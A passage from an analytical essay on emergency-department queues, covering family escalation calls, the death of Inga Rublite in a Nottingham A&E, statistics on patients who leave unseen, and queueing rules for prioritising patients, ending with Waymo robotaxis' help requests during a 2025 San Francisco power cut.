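Such a line could move patients with the most insistent families ahead of sicker patients who keep quiet. The inquiry wrote that similar systems in Australia and abroad had shown "no evidence of overuse". However, it was recommending the line, and its general assurance is weaker evidence than call figures.

The East Metropolitan Health Service, which runs Royal Perth and other public hospitals, counted 114 calls after its hospitals adopted the new system (EMHS 2022). In 76 of them, the caller asked for an escalation of clinical care. Of those 76 patients, 26 needed clinical intervention where they were and 2 had to move to another ward or department, so 37% of the requests for escalation led to some change in care.

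Whether 37% is high depends on what counts as a justified call. An intervention could be anything from emergency treatment to a better painkiller, so the figure isn't comparable with the 8% of monitor alarms that were true in the earlier example, which counted only serious illness. A transfer is closer to that standard, and 2 of the 76 calls (2.6%) led to one. That is slightly above the 2% threshold used earlier for chest pain, but two cases are far too few to show that the true rate exceeds it. The calls also came from both wards and emergency departments, and families in emergency departments wait longer without a diagnosis and may call more often.

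The other 48 calls for clinical escalation also took staff time. If a senior nurse spent 15 minutes on each, they took 12 hours in total, spread over several hospitals and many months. That is a small amount, but it could grow if the line became better known, so hospitals would need to keep counting the calls.

WA Country Health Service's *Aishwarya's CARE Call* describes one successful call to the line, in which a mother, Karen, asked for a gynaecologist to see her daughter Amy. The gynaecologist arrived almost as soon as the call ended and booked Amy for urgent surgery the next day. The health service would naturally choose a good example, so this one doesn't show how often calls turn out that way.

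The worry about insistence is strongest if a call moves the patient up the queue, and much weaker if it only gets them an assessment, with their rank depending on what the assessment finds. When the Perth nurse saw Aishwarya ahead of ten others, each of them waited about 11 minutes longer for the nurse. If Aishwarya had turned out to have a stomach virus, that delay would have been the only harm to the others in the queue.

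According to PM Lawyers, her parents had seen a large sign on the way in warning of waits of four to six hours and saying that the hospital would not tolerate abuse, and they held back because they did not want to seem abusive. They also told the inquiry that their culture made them reluctant to pressure staff. Like them, Sreekumar's family in Edmonton could only appeal to the staff already looking after him.

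The call figures leave out families like these if they never call, as well as patients who come alone and are too ill to call. A high share of justified calls could mean that people call too rarely, and only when they are desperate. Leaflets in Burmese help with the language barrier but don't make families less reluctant to call. If a nurse is still in the waiting room, they can also reach people who don't call by asking every patient or relative on each round whether things have got worse.

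## Patients who leave without being seen, and a Nottingham patient wrongly recorded as gone

A nurse on a round can only speak to the patients they can find. On the night of 19 January 2024, Inga Rublite, 39, was waiting at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham, out of sight of the staff member calling out names. Staff called her three times over more than two hours, got no answer and recorded her as discharged. Ten minutes later they found her on the floor with her coat over her face, having a seizure.

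### Three calls in Nottingham

Rublite, a mother of two from Latvia, was on a break at her warehouse job at about noon when she got a sudden headache that she compared to being hit by a brick. Later that day she phoned 111, the health service's advice line, and said she also had neck pain and blurred vision. A clinician told her to go to hospital. The wait for an ambulance was several hours, so a neighbour drove her, according to The Guardian's *Inga Rublite timeline*. She arrived at about 10.30 pm. The department had room for 36 people, but 76 were already waiting, according to BBC News' *'Missed chances' over death of mum found under coat in A&E*.

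The coroner, Elizabeth Didcock, found that the nurse had triaged Rublite appropriately but that staff then missed two opportunities to diagnose her. The first was a discussion of her symptoms with a junior member of the medical staff, after which nobody sent her for a CT scan. A senior doctor should have handled the discussion, but the one on duty for such decisions was helping elsewhere. Robinson (2024) reported in *NHS staff ‘missed opportunities’ to diagnose dying woman in A&E, inquest told* that Didcock thought a senior doctor would probably have ordered a scan and that it would have shown bleeding in the brain.

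The second opportunity came at 2.07 am, when staff took the readings that had been due at about one o'clock. Rublite's pain had gone from mild to severe and her heart was beating faster. Nobody escalated her case. Her neighbour had gone home by then, so she had no one with her to go to the desk.

Staff called Rublite's name at 4.30, 5.26 and 6.50. They also said they had rung her mobile, although her twin sister said the phone showed no missed call. A matron told the inquest that staff would probably have walked past Rublite during the night, according to BBC News' *Mum died of seizure after being found under coat at A&E*. Rublite was behind a door and looked asleep. Robert Jamieson, a consultant at the hospital, said that obvious things did not get done under the constant pressure to deal with the next patient.

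Rublite died on 22 January. Didcock said that even if the hospital had admitted her, as it should have, she would still have had a second, rapid and devastating bleed. If so, the unanswered calls did not cause her death. But the staff didn't know what was wrong with her when they took her off the list, and would presumably have done the same to a patient with a treatable illness. Didcock ordered the hospital trust to report on its progress in reducing the risk of preventable deaths, and the trust began a review of its nurse staffing, according to RCNi's *Hospital reviews ED staffing after woman found dying under a coat*.

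### Silence after a patient's name

Didcock was struck by how seldom staff had called Rublite. She would have expected another call 10 to 15 minutes after each unanswered one, but the gaps were 56 and 84 minutes. On Didcock's schedule, the third call would have come by five o'clock, and if staff had then searched the department, they would have found Rublite two hours sooner. But if they had just discharged her from the system, as they did at 6.50, she might have lain there just as long.

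An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 patients don't answer the first call. Of these, 900 have left, 95 are in the toilet, outside or asleep, and 5 are too ill to answer. Each repeat call reaches two-thirds of the patients who are still there and well enough to answer.

| Calls without an answer | Gone | Still there and well | Still there and too ill to answer | Too ill, as a share of those still there |
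|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| Two | 900 | 32 | 5 | 14% |
| Three | 900 | 11 | 5 | 31% |

After three unanswered calls, staff who assume the patient has left are right 98% of the time, so they will seldom learn from experience to doubt it. But by then most of the harmless reasons why a patient still in the building might not answer have been ruled out, and almost a third of those patients are in danger.

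About 0.5% of the 916 people who have not answered three calls are too ill to answer. The 2% threshold used earlier for chest pain was for prompt care from a doctor. If a doctor's assessment takes 20 minutes and a search takes 3, the threshold for a search is about 0.3%, so the search is worthwhile. One search can also cover everyone who has failed to answer in the past hour. A search would take longer in a very large hospital, where patients wander off to a café or another floor. Staff there might do better to search the waiting room and toilets and then phone the patient.

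Silence can be just as ambiguous when an AI agent's help request goes unanswered.

### What the measure counts

Hospitals record a patient as having "left without being seen" when the patient leaves, or staff think they have left, before a clinician has fully assessed them. The record seldom gives the reason. One patient may pass a kidney stone while waiting and go home well. Another may give up after five hours and see a family doctor the next day, and a third may drive to a hospital across town. Charlene Snow, 67, went home after seven hours in a Nova Scotia emergency department and died less than an hour later, as CTV News reported in *A senior who gave up waiting in an ER after 7 hours*. All of these patients are counted in the same total, as is a patient like Rublite, who was wrongly recorded as gone, unless somebody corrects the record.

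The recorded departure time is often a guess too. A patient who leaves at one o'clock may stay on the list until staff give up calling at four, and the hospital's data will include three hours of waiting that didn't happen.

Definitions also differ in when a patient counts as "seen". In *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a comparison of walk-outs at three American hospitals, 84 patients at one New Jersey hospital left without being seen between March and June 2019, which was 0.5% of visits. Another 556 left against medical advice or disappeared partway through their care. Counting all of them gives 3.9%, nearly eight times as many. (The published total is 4.36%, because it counts the 84 twice.)

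### Rates in England, Canada and the United States

The latest national figures are not strictly comparable, partly because of these definitions.

| Place and period | Share of visits | Patients counted |
|---|---|---|
| United States, end of 2021 | 2.1% | Left before a clinical evaluation |
| England, May 2026 | 5.0% | Left before being seen for treatment |
| Northern Ireland, June 2026 | 6.8% | Left before treatment was complete |
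| Canada, 2024–25 | 7.7% | Left before seeing a physician |

In England, 5.0% of patients, or about 118,000 people, left without being seen in one month, according to NHS England's *Provisional Accident and Emergency Quality Indicators for England, May 2026, by provider* (2026). Temple's *Accident and emergency (A&E) waiting times* puts the share at 2.0% in October 2019 and 5.1% in October 2025, so it rose steeply and may now have levelled off. These figures include walk-in centres for minor injuries, where waits are usually short, so the share at major hospitals is probably higher. The figure for Northern Ireland, from the Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Emergency care waiting time statistics, April–June 2026* (2026), includes people who left after a doctor had seen them, so it can't be used to tell whether more patients give up waiting there than in England.

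The Canadian figure, about 1.2 million visits, comes from the Canadian Institute for Health Information, as reported in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *ED wait times on the rise across Canada* (2026). The think tank MEI counted 1,267,736 patients who left untreated in 2024, according to CFAX 1070's *Nearly 143,000 BC residents left an ER without treatment in 2024*. But CBC News' *Roughly 500,000 Canadians left ERs before seeing a doctor last year* (2025) gives less than half that number. MEI's figures for Ontario and British Columbia alone total about 436,000, so CBC probably used a narrower definition or had data from fewer provinces.

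Rates also vary widely around the national average. MEI put Ontario's at 4.9%, according to CP24's *Nearly 300K people left Ontario emergency rooms without treatment last year* (2025). The New Brunswick Health Council's *Left the Emergency Department without being seen* gives a provincial rate of 11.5% for 2023–24, with 20.0% in one of the Moncton area's two hospital networks and 9.1% in the other. At the Health Sciences Centre in Winnipeg, Manitoba's largest emergency department, the share of adults who staff believed had left without being seen rose from roughly 11% in 2020 to more than 25% in 2025, Global News reported.

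The American series is the oldest. *Monthly Rates of Patients Who Left Before Accessing Care* (Janke, Melnick and Venkatesh, 2022) followed a national sample of hospitals from 2017 to 2021. The rate nearly doubled in that time, from 1.1% to 2.1%, and at the worst-performing hospitals it rose from 4.3% to 10%, according to BenefitsPRO's *More patients leaving emergency departments before being medically evaluated, study finds* (2022). However, *Patterns in Patient Encounters and Emergency Department Capacity in California, 2011-2021* found no clear trend in the number of patients leaving over a longer period. The number was 303,560 in 2011 and 315,023 in 2021, and it rose and fell in between. The national rise may therefore reflect a low starting year rather than a long-term trend.

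*Emergency Department Overcrowding Despite Lower Post-Pandemic Volumes* compared 2019 with 2024 at four large Italian emergency departments. Visits fell by 5.5%, mainly because fewer people came with low-priority problems, but the number of patients who left without being seen rose by 17.1%. The typical wait for a doctor grew from 51 to 58 minutes, and the departments were more crowded.

### Who leaves

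Mataloni, Colais and colleagues (2018), in *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment*, describe the typical leaver as a young man with a low-urgency rank and a long wait. Liu, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Multistate model of the patient flow process in the pediatric emergency department*, found that 4.6% of 75,591 patients at an American children's hospital left without being seen. Patients at level 5 left at 3.7 times the rate of those at levels 1 and 2, and no child at level 1 left. Black patients left slightly more often than white patients, while Hispanic patients left about half as often. Each additional doctor on duty was associated with a 5% lower rate of leaving.

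The odds of leaving also fell with every additional $10,000 of household income in earlier research cited by *Beyond Wait Times*, a 2026 study of patients' neighbourhoods. Someone who would lose a night's pay by staying, or who has nobody to look after the children, may leave with the same illness that a richer patient would wait to have treated.

More urgent patients also leave without being seen. McNaughton, Austin and colleagues (2024), in *Turbulence in the system*, counted 131,318 adults in Ontario who left in the year to March 2023, and almost half were at level 3. Another 16,963 were at level 2, where the Canadian target is to see a doctor within 15 minutes. They made up 12.9% of those who left, compared with 9.2% in the six years before the pandemic. A low rank can also be wrong if the triage was poor. Aishwarya Aswath was in category 4, and if her parents had given up waiting and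 taken her home, she would have looked like an ordinary low-urgency leaver in the data.

### What happened to leavers in Ontario

For years, the best evidence on what happens to these patients was an Ontario study published in the BMJ in 2011. It compared 617,011 visits between 2003 and 2008 in which the patient left unseen with almost 14 million in which a doctor sent the patient home. Patients who left unseen were less likely to die within seven days, even after adjustment for age, triage level, main complaint and other differences. Their adjusted risk of hospital admission was lower if they had been triaged as low urgency and about the same if they had been triaged as high urgency.

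McNaughton and colleagues found more worrying results in later data from the same province. Adults who left in 2022–23 had a 14% higher adjusted risk of death or admission within seven days than those who left between 2014 and 2020. For death alone, the increase was 46%, with a margin of error from 18% to 81%.

| Within seven days | Left, 2003–08 | Seen and sent home, 2003–08 | Adults who left, 2014–20 | Adults who left, 2022–23 |
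|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 0.029% | 0.075% | 0.054% | 0.084% |
| Admitted to hospital | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. The older one compared leavers with people who stayed, and the newer one compared leavers with earlier leavers. Leavers in 2022–23 may still have done better than patients whom a doctor saw and sent home that year, but McNaughton and colleagues did not make that comparison.

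The 2.9% in the third column is also not directly comparable with the 1.6% in the first. About 27% of the patients who left in the BMJ study were under 18, and children seldom need admission. But even if none of those children had been admitted, the rate for adults would have been only about 2.1%. Other differences in method could explain part of the remaining gap. For example, the older study left out the quietest departments and could count the same person several times, while the newer one counted only each person's first departure in each period.

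The studies also differed in whether they adjusted for triage level. The BMJ study did, so it compared the outcomes of patients who left with those of similarly ranked patients who stayed. McNaughton and colleagues deliberately did not, because they thought a change in who leaves could be part of the explanation. Some of the 14% may therefore reflect sicker people leaving, rather than a greater danger from leaving with a given illness. That would still be a problem for hospitals, which should have treated those patients.

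A rough calculation shows how much sicker the additional leavers might be. Before the pandemic, about 31 of every 1,000 adult visits ended with the patient leaving, and in 2022–23 about 49 did. If the first 31 still had a 2.9% risk of death or admission, the extra 18 would need a risk of about 4.3%, or one and a half times as high, to bring the average up to the observed 3.4%. One possible reading is that when waits are moderate, those who leave are mostly people who can safely do so, and as waits lengthen, people who need care start to leave too. But the risk could also have risen for everybody, for instance because care after the visit got worse. About 39% of leavers saw a doctor outside hospital within a week in both periods, but many more of those appointments were by phone or video in 2022–23.

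In the year to March 2023, only 110 patients who left without being seen died within seven days, or about one in 1,200. At the earlier risk, about 75 would have died, so the increase amounts to about 35 deaths in a province of about 15 million people. The risk of death was still 24% higher after 30 days, but McNaughton and colleagues doubt that an emergency visit alone can explain a death several weeks later.

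Neither study shows that leaving is safe for someone who is getting worse. People who feel better are more likely to leave, so leavers as a group look healthy even if some of them deteriorate. Both studies also probably miss patients like Rublite, because staff who find a "departed" patient on the floor and treat her will normally correct the record, so she no longer counts as someone who left.

### Shorter queues and lower rates of leaving

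At 6.50 am the Nottingham waiting list got one patient shorter, although nobody had treated Rublite and she had not moved. A queue shrinks whenever the patients seen and the patients leaving together outnumber the new arrivals. If 20 people arrive in an hour, doctors see 16 and 4 leave, the queue stays the same. If 20 arrive the next night, doctors see only 13 and 9 leave, the queue falls by two. A manager who looked only at its length would think the second night had gone better. (Queueing theorists call such departures abandonment.)

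National waiting-time figures have a similar weakness. England aims to discharge, transfer or admit 95% of A&E patients within four hours, and the share meeting that target rose from 70.8% in 2022–23 to 74.9% in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Over a longer period, the share who spent 12 hours or more in the department also rose, from around 3% before the pandemic to around 10%. A hospital can meet the four-hour target more often by treating minor injuries quickly while the sickest patients still wait all night for a bed. In May 2026, half of England's patients spent no more than 2 hours 41 minutes in A&E, and one in twenty spent more than 14 hours 42 minutes.

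A lower rate of patients leaving without being seen is better news than a shorter queue, because it is hard to achieve without making the wait more bearable. But the rate can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safety. Alberta's new triage physicians could reduce it on their first day by speaking to each patient for two minutes, because anyone who then walked out would count as "seen", even if they went home before a scan or a blood test. Alberta would need to count those later departures too before claiming an improvement.

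The BMJ study found essentially no relationship between a hospital's yearly rate of patients leaving without being seen and its patients' risk of death within a week. The risk was related to how long similar patients spent in the department on the same shift. When the average was six hours or more, the odds of death among patients who went home, whether or not they had been seen, were 1.7 to 1.8 times as high as when it was under an hour. This is a good reason not to judge a hospital's safety only by its rate of leaving. However, half of the hospitals had rates between 2.5% and 4.8%, so the result may not hold at 25%.

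A hospital could learn more by breaking the rate down by triage level. Ten fewer departures at level 2 means that ten people who needed a doctor within minutes stayed long enough to have a chance of seeing one, while the same drop at level 5 may only mean that the waiting room is more comfortable. The hospital could also phone patients the next day if they had left from levels 2 and 3. At Ontario's 2022–23 figures, that would be about 220 calls a day across the province, and some of the people who answered would still be ill enough to come back.

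## A queue model in which waiting patients deteriorate or leave

Testing a new ranking rule on real patients may harm them before anyone notices that the rule is bad, so queueing theorists first compare rules in mathematical models. Their simplest rule for choosing the next patient depends on how much harm each additional minute of waiting does and how long treatment takes. This rule needs changes when patients get worse or leave while waiting.

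### The delay-cost rule

Suppose one doctor is free and two patients are waiting. Delay causes patient X 10 units of harm an hour, and X needs 60 minutes of treatment. Delay causes patient Y 6 units of harm an hour, and Y needs 15 minutes. The table shows the harm to each patient up to the end of their treatment.

| Order | Cost for X | Cost for Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y first | 10 × 1.25 hours = 12.5 | 6 × 0.25 hours = 1.5 | 14 |
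| X first | 10 × 1 hour = 10 | 6 × 1.25 hours = 7.5 | 17.5 |

Putting Y first delays X by 15 minutes, which costs 2.5 units. Putting X first delays Y by an hour, which costs 6.

The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a queue. The doctor should divide each patient's delay cost by their treatment time, which gives 10 ÷ 1 = 10 for X and 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 for Y, and start with the patient who has the highest result. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the delay cost per hour and μ is the number of such patients one doctor could treat in an hour. Severity matters only through c. A person answering questions from AI agents could rank them the same way. The costs don't have to be exact, because Y belongs first as long as Y's true delay cost is above 2.5 units an hour. A nurse could overestimate it by a factor of two and still get the order right.

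The rule gives the best order for a fixed group of patients with constant costs and known treatment times, because swapping any two neighbours who break it lowers the total cost. It is still optimal when new patients keep arriving, if costs are constant and treatment times are exponential (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026, *LookAhead*). Treatment times are exponential when the time a treatment has already taken gives no clue to how much longer it will last.

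### Costs that rise during the wait

Most patients' delay costs change as they wait. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking patients by their current delay cost fails when there is a deadline, even if the costs are kept up to date. If a patient can safely wait four hours and then starts to lose 10 units an hour, the current cost is zero for the whole four hours, so the patient moves up only after the harm has begun. In the paper's simulations, moving such jobs up before their deadlines substantially reduced the total cost.

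They propose ranking patients by the cost they are likely to have after a random look-ahead time. This time averages 1/(μ − λ) hours, where λ is the number of patients of the same kind who arrive each hour. That is roughly how long a patient takes to get through treatment after moving ahead of the other kinds. If a doctor could treat four such patients an hour (μ = 4) and two arrive (λ = 2), the average look-ahead is 30 minutes. If three arrive, it is an hour.

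Now suppose everyone else in the queue has a constant delay cost of 1 unit an hour and the same typical treatment time. With d hours left before the deadline, the first patient's expected later cost is

10 × e^(−(μ − λ)d).

This reaches 1 when d = ln 10 ÷ (μ − λ). The patient should therefore go ahead of the others earlier in a busier department, about 69 minutes before the deadline if two such patients arrive an hour and 138 minutes if three do.

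Gurushankar and colleagues proved that, among rules that score each patient by kind and time waited, this one is the best for a queue with two kinds of patient, one whose cost can rise and one whose cost is constant. They leave open whether a rule that took account of the whole queue might do better. Their proof also assumes that the doctor can interrupt a treatment, which is reasonable for a sprained ankle but not for an operation.

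The result supports re-triaging a patient based on a forecast, before the readings become alarming. But it assumes that staff know how the harm from waiting will grow for each patient, and nobody could have known that from Ruth's first readings.

### Patients who leave, and waits that lengthen treatment

A patient who goes home stops adding to the cost of the queue, at least in the model. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian, 2025) describes an earlier rule for overloaded queues that accounts for this by also dividing by the rate at which patients leave.

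Suppose patients in two groups, A and B, each need 15 minutes with the doctor. Group A patients have a delay penalty of 6 units an hour and leave after an average of one hour if untreated. Group B patients have a delay penalty of 4 units an hour and leave after an average of four hours. The ordinary rule puts group A first. But an untreated patient adds an average of only 6 units before leaving in group A, compared with 16 in group B, so the adjusted rule puts group B first.

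This rule is uncomfortable because it favours the patients least likely to leave and assumes that those who do leave suffer no further harm, which was not true for Charlene Snow. Adding the same penalty for every departure doesn't change the order. The impatient group goes first only if leaving harms its members by at least 10 units more than it harms the others. To apply the rule sensibly, a hospital would need to know what happens to patients in each group after they leave.

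The rule also depends on the overload lasting, because in a short rush the patient group doesn't have time to build up its 16 units. *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) predicts good results from the rule in a system that incurs 76% of its cost during two overloaded hours, but poor results when the rule ranks people who seldom leave above people who often do.

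Waiting can also make treatment take longer. Suppose ten patients arrive each hour and four doctors each need 20 minutes per patient, so they can treat 12 an hour. After a bad night, the waiting patients are sicker and need 26 minutes each. The doctors can now treat only about nine an hour, so the queue keeps growing even though arrivals are back to normal. Dong and colleagues show that a queue like this can get stuck at a high level, and that the ordinary delay-cost rule can then perform very badly. It may be better to accept higher delay costs now to prevent this. In their case study of admissions to rehabilitation, where delays lengthened some patients' stays more than others', a computed policy that accounted for this effect cut the average wait by 2.5 days compared with the historical record.

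### Earning priority by waiting

Ranking patients by delay cost can leave someone with a low delay cost waiting all night. Kleinrock (1964), thinking of computer jobs, proposed in *A delay dependent queue discipline* that everyone in a queue should start with zero priority and gain it steadily, at a rate that depends on their class. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013) adapted the idea to health care in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, and call it accumulating priority. Whenever a doctor becomes free, the patient with the most priority goes next.

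Suppose a level 3 patient gains 1 point a minute and a level 2 patient gains 4. If the level 2 patient arrives 60 minutes after the level 3 patient, both have 80 points 20 minutes later, and the level 2 patient is ahead from then on.

Those first 20 minutes are a problem because the Canadian target for level 2 is 15 minutes. A head start of 15 points would bring the overtaking forward to minute 75, just in time to meet the target. Stanford and colleagues suggest starting scores as an extension of their model, and cite an earlier simulation in which a score with a starting value matched the behaviour of a real emergency service better than fixed priorities did. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) covers a variant in which the less urgent class gains no points until a fixed delay has passed.

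Stanford and colleagues tested the points system on two of the Canadian targets. In their example, one doctor sees only level 4 and level 5 patients, one of each arrives every 25 minutes on average, and treatment averages 10 minutes. Level 4 patients earn 1 point a minute. The doctor can meet both targets if level 5 patients earn slightly less than half a point a minute. But if arrivals rise by 12.5%, which takes the doctor from 80% busy to 90%, no rate for level 5 meets both targets, and the department needs more doctors or fewer patients.

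### Re-triage and the points already earned

A hospital using points has to decide what happens to a patient's points at re-triage. Suppose the level 3 patient gets worse and a nurse moves them to level 2 at minute 40. The table compares their score at minute 100 with the score of the level 2 patient who arrived at minute 60.

| Patient | Points at minute 100 |
|---|---|
| First patient, no re-triage | 100 |
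| Newcomer at level 2 | 160 |
| First patient, re-triaged, clock restarted | 4 × 60 = 240 |
| First patient, re-triaged, points kept | 40 + 4 × 60 = 280 |

Re-triage puts the first patient ahead of the newcomer under either policy. Restarting the clock treats the first patient like a level 2 patient who arrived at minute 40, and keeping the points treats them like one who arrived at minute 30. Among level 2 patients, the choice therefore affects only whether the first patient goes ahead of those who arrived between minutes 30 and 40.

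However, restarting the clock can move a worsening patient down the queue. At minute 40, that patient's score drops from 40 to zero, while a stable level 3 patient who arrived at minute 10 has 30 points. The sicker patient doesn't catch up until minute 50, so a doctor who becomes free before then will see the stable patient first. Letting the worsening patient keep the points already accumulated avoids this.

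If the nurse is instead correcting a triage mistake and the patient belonged in level 2 from the start, there is a case for recalculating the score from arrival, which would give 400 points at minute 100. In either case, the points are partly a reward for having waited, which is fair but isn't the same as delay cost.

### Waiting for a bed in a model hospital

*Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (Khokhar, O'Reilly and Turner, July 2026) combines changing urgency, adjustable priority and departures in a single model. Its example is a queue for hospital beds, so the waits are longer than those to first see a doctor. The hospital has 80 beds and 20 waiting places, and anyone who arrives when all 100 are full goes elsewhere. Patients are either "complex" or "other", and an "other" patient can become complex while waiting.

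Three numbers describe the state of the hospital at any moment: the total number of patients, the number of complex patients in beds, and the number of complex patients waiting. If they are 90, 36 and 3, all 80 beds are full, 44 of them with "other" patients, and 10 people are waiting, 7 of them "other".

The state changes when a patient arrives, is discharged from a bed, becomes complex or gives up waiting. If a bed becomes free while both types are waiting, the hospital chooses the probability that a complex patient gets it, up to 100%, which always puts complex patients first. A patient who becomes complex joins the back of the complex queue, so the time they have already waited doesn't count toward their place in it.

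| | Complex | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per day | 5.80 | 17.90 |
| Average stay in a bed (days) | 6.59 | 2.43 |
| Chance of discharge, as a daily rate | 0.152 | 0.411 |

The lengths of stay and patient mix come from a large Australian hospital's records. Khokhar and colleagues chose the total number of arrivals to suit a hospital of this size. They also assumed that an "other" patient becomes complex after waiting eight hours on average (a rate of three per day), but did not measure this.

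In the state described above, the model has 23.7 arrivals a day, about 23.6 discharges and 7 × 3 = 21 changes of type. That makes 68.3 events a day, so the next one comes after 21 minutes on average and has a 31% chance of being a change of type. A patient's expected wait equals the expected time to the next event plus the expected wait after it, averaged over the possible events. Solving this equation for all possible states together gives the expected waits. To follow one patient, Khokhar and colleagues also had to track that patient's place in the queue, which gave them 268,191 states.

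They set the rate of leaving to zero in all their examples because the patients in their data were too ill to go elsewhere. The model can handle departures, but they didn't test this. If "other" patients left after 24 hours on average, three-quarters of those who didn't get a bed first would become complex and a quarter would leave.

### Why both types can wait less

The clearest results are for a full hospital with 30 complex and 50 "other" patients in the beds. The table gives the expected wait for the last person in each of two queues. In the first, a complex patient is behind 19 complex patients. In the second, an "other" patient is behind 2 complex patients and 17 "other" patients.

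| Chance that a free bed goes to a complex patient | Last complex patient (hours) | Last "other" patient (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| 80% | 24.6 | 16.3 |
| 60% | 29.3 | 17.7 |
| 50% | 31.7 | 18.7 |

Giving complex patients more priority shortens both waits. The last "other" patient is unlikely to get a bed soon, and has a 63% chance of becoming complex within 8 hours in the queue and an 86% chance within 16. Once that happens, the patient benefits from the priority that complex patients get.

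If patients never change type, the same "other" patient waits 25.3 hours when complex patients always go first. Allowing changes of type cuts this wait by almost ten hours, whereas moving from 50% to 100% priority saves only three. Khokhar and colleagues describe a change of type as a decision by staff to relabel a patient who has become sick enough, so in this example re-triage affects the wait more than how strongly the hospital favours its urgent patients.

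Some patients wait slightly longer when patients can change type. An "other" patient in fifth place waits 6.8 hours, compared with 6.4 hours when patients can't change type, because some patients further back get worse and move ahead.

The shorter wait is also partly bad news, because the last "other" patient usually gets a bed sooner by becoming sicker. A hospital that looked only at average waits would count this as an improvement. Khokhar and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier models with absolute priority, in which less urgent patients may get no care until they deteriorate, and then need more.

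### The warning about congestion

Khokhar and colleagues warn that giving complex patients more priority is unlikely to be the right policy in a congested hospital. In their long-run results, the hospital is full 4.7% of the time and sends away 1.12 patients a day if complex patients always go first, compared with 4.1% and 0.96 if "other" patients do. This is probably because a complex patient occupies a bed 2.7 times as long. By the delay-cost rule, a complex patient should get the bed first only if their delay cost is more than 2.7 times as high.

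These long-run figures could greatly understate the problem, because they don't fit the stated rate of deterioration. When complex patients always go first, the hospital has 85.6 patients on average, and only 0.2 of those waiting are complex. At least 5.4 "other" patients must therefore be waiting, and at three changes a day each, at least 16 of them would become complex every day and later need a bed. But the reported average of 36.4 complex patients in beds implies only 5.5 complex discharges a day, which is the number who were already complex on arrival, so the averages match a hospital in which no patient changes type.

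This casts doubt on the long-run waits too. With patients changing type, Khokhar and colleagues report waits of 53 minutes for complex patients and 7.6 hours for "other" patients at 100% priority, compared with 2.4 and 8.2 hours at 50%. The waits for the last patient in a full queue are more reliable, because they are calculated from a specified queue and don't depend on the averages. Khokhar and colleagues could not check any of the waits against real ones, because their data did not include waits by place in the queue.

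If nearly everyone became complex while waiting and then stayed 6.59 days, 80 beds could take only about 12 patients a day (80 ÷ 6.59), roughly half of those who arrive. Dong and colleagues describe the same trap. In that situation, giving some beds to less urgent patients before they deteriorate could shorten the wait for complex patients as well.

### Patients close to a deadline

Delay cost can fall as a patient waits. If a patient will die unless surgery ends within the hour, each minute matters until the surgery can no longer finish in time. After that, further delay doesn't change whether the patient dies. The proof by Gurushankar and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a patient's delay cost never falls.

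Master, Chan and Bambos (2016), in *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value*, studied jobs that lose value over time, with disaster victims waiting for surgery as their main example. All the patients are there at the start, and surgeons can't interrupt an operation. The best order is too hard to compute for large groups, so they compared simple rules. These included operating first on the patient with the nearest deadline, and operating first on the patient with the highest expected benefit per hour of surgery, based on the benefit left when the operation ends.

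One of their examples, put in terms of patients, has one surgeon and two people who will die without surgery. Anna's operation must end within one hour and Ben's within two. Each operation takes one hour with probability p and two hours otherwise. If the surgeon starts with Anna, she survives with probability p, and Ben survives only if both operations are short, so the expected number of survivors is p + p². If the surgeon starts with Ben, Ben certainly survives and Anna certainly dies.

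| Chance of a short operation | Expected survivors, Anna first | Expected survivors, Ben first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.71 | 1 |
| 62% | about 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 1 |

Going by the nearest deadline works well when operations are reliably short, and badly when they often overrun.

Master and colleagues also simulated 24 hours in a hospital with six operating rooms after a disaster. With up to 75 patients, the nearest-deadline rule got more than 95% of them into surgery before their final deadlines. This was better than the other rules, although the total health benefit was slightly lower. With 100 or more patients, the rule did far worse, because patients with little time left and long operations filled the rooms while others who could have benefited more missed their deadlines. The results of ranking by benefit per hour worsened much less. Master and colleagues advise against using the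 nearest-deadline rule for patients, because a hospital can't easily tell in advance when it will have too many patients for the rule to work well. However, their simulation had no new arrivals, unlike a real emergency department.

The nearest-deadline rule puts patients last once their deadline has passed, but it can still send someone to surgery who can no longer be saved. Suppose one patient has 30 minutes to live, another has 90, and each needs a 60-minute operation. Under the rule, the patient with 30 minutes goes first and dies during the operation. The second operation would end after 120 minutes, too late for the patient with 90. Operating on the patient with 90 minutes first would save that patient.

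In the model, the surgeon knows both deadlines exactly, but real staff can only estimate them. If they wrongly decide that a patient is past saving, their decision may cause the death they predicted. Waiting can still harm a patient whom surgery can't save, because the patient may be in severe pain, but a nurse can give morphine without an operating room.

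## Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

In the queueing models, each patient deteriorates independently of the others. But on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage led a fleet of driverless taxis run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, to request human help at about the same time.

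### From noon to six o'clock

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a help request asking a person to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo (2026) explained this to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stayed where they were and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

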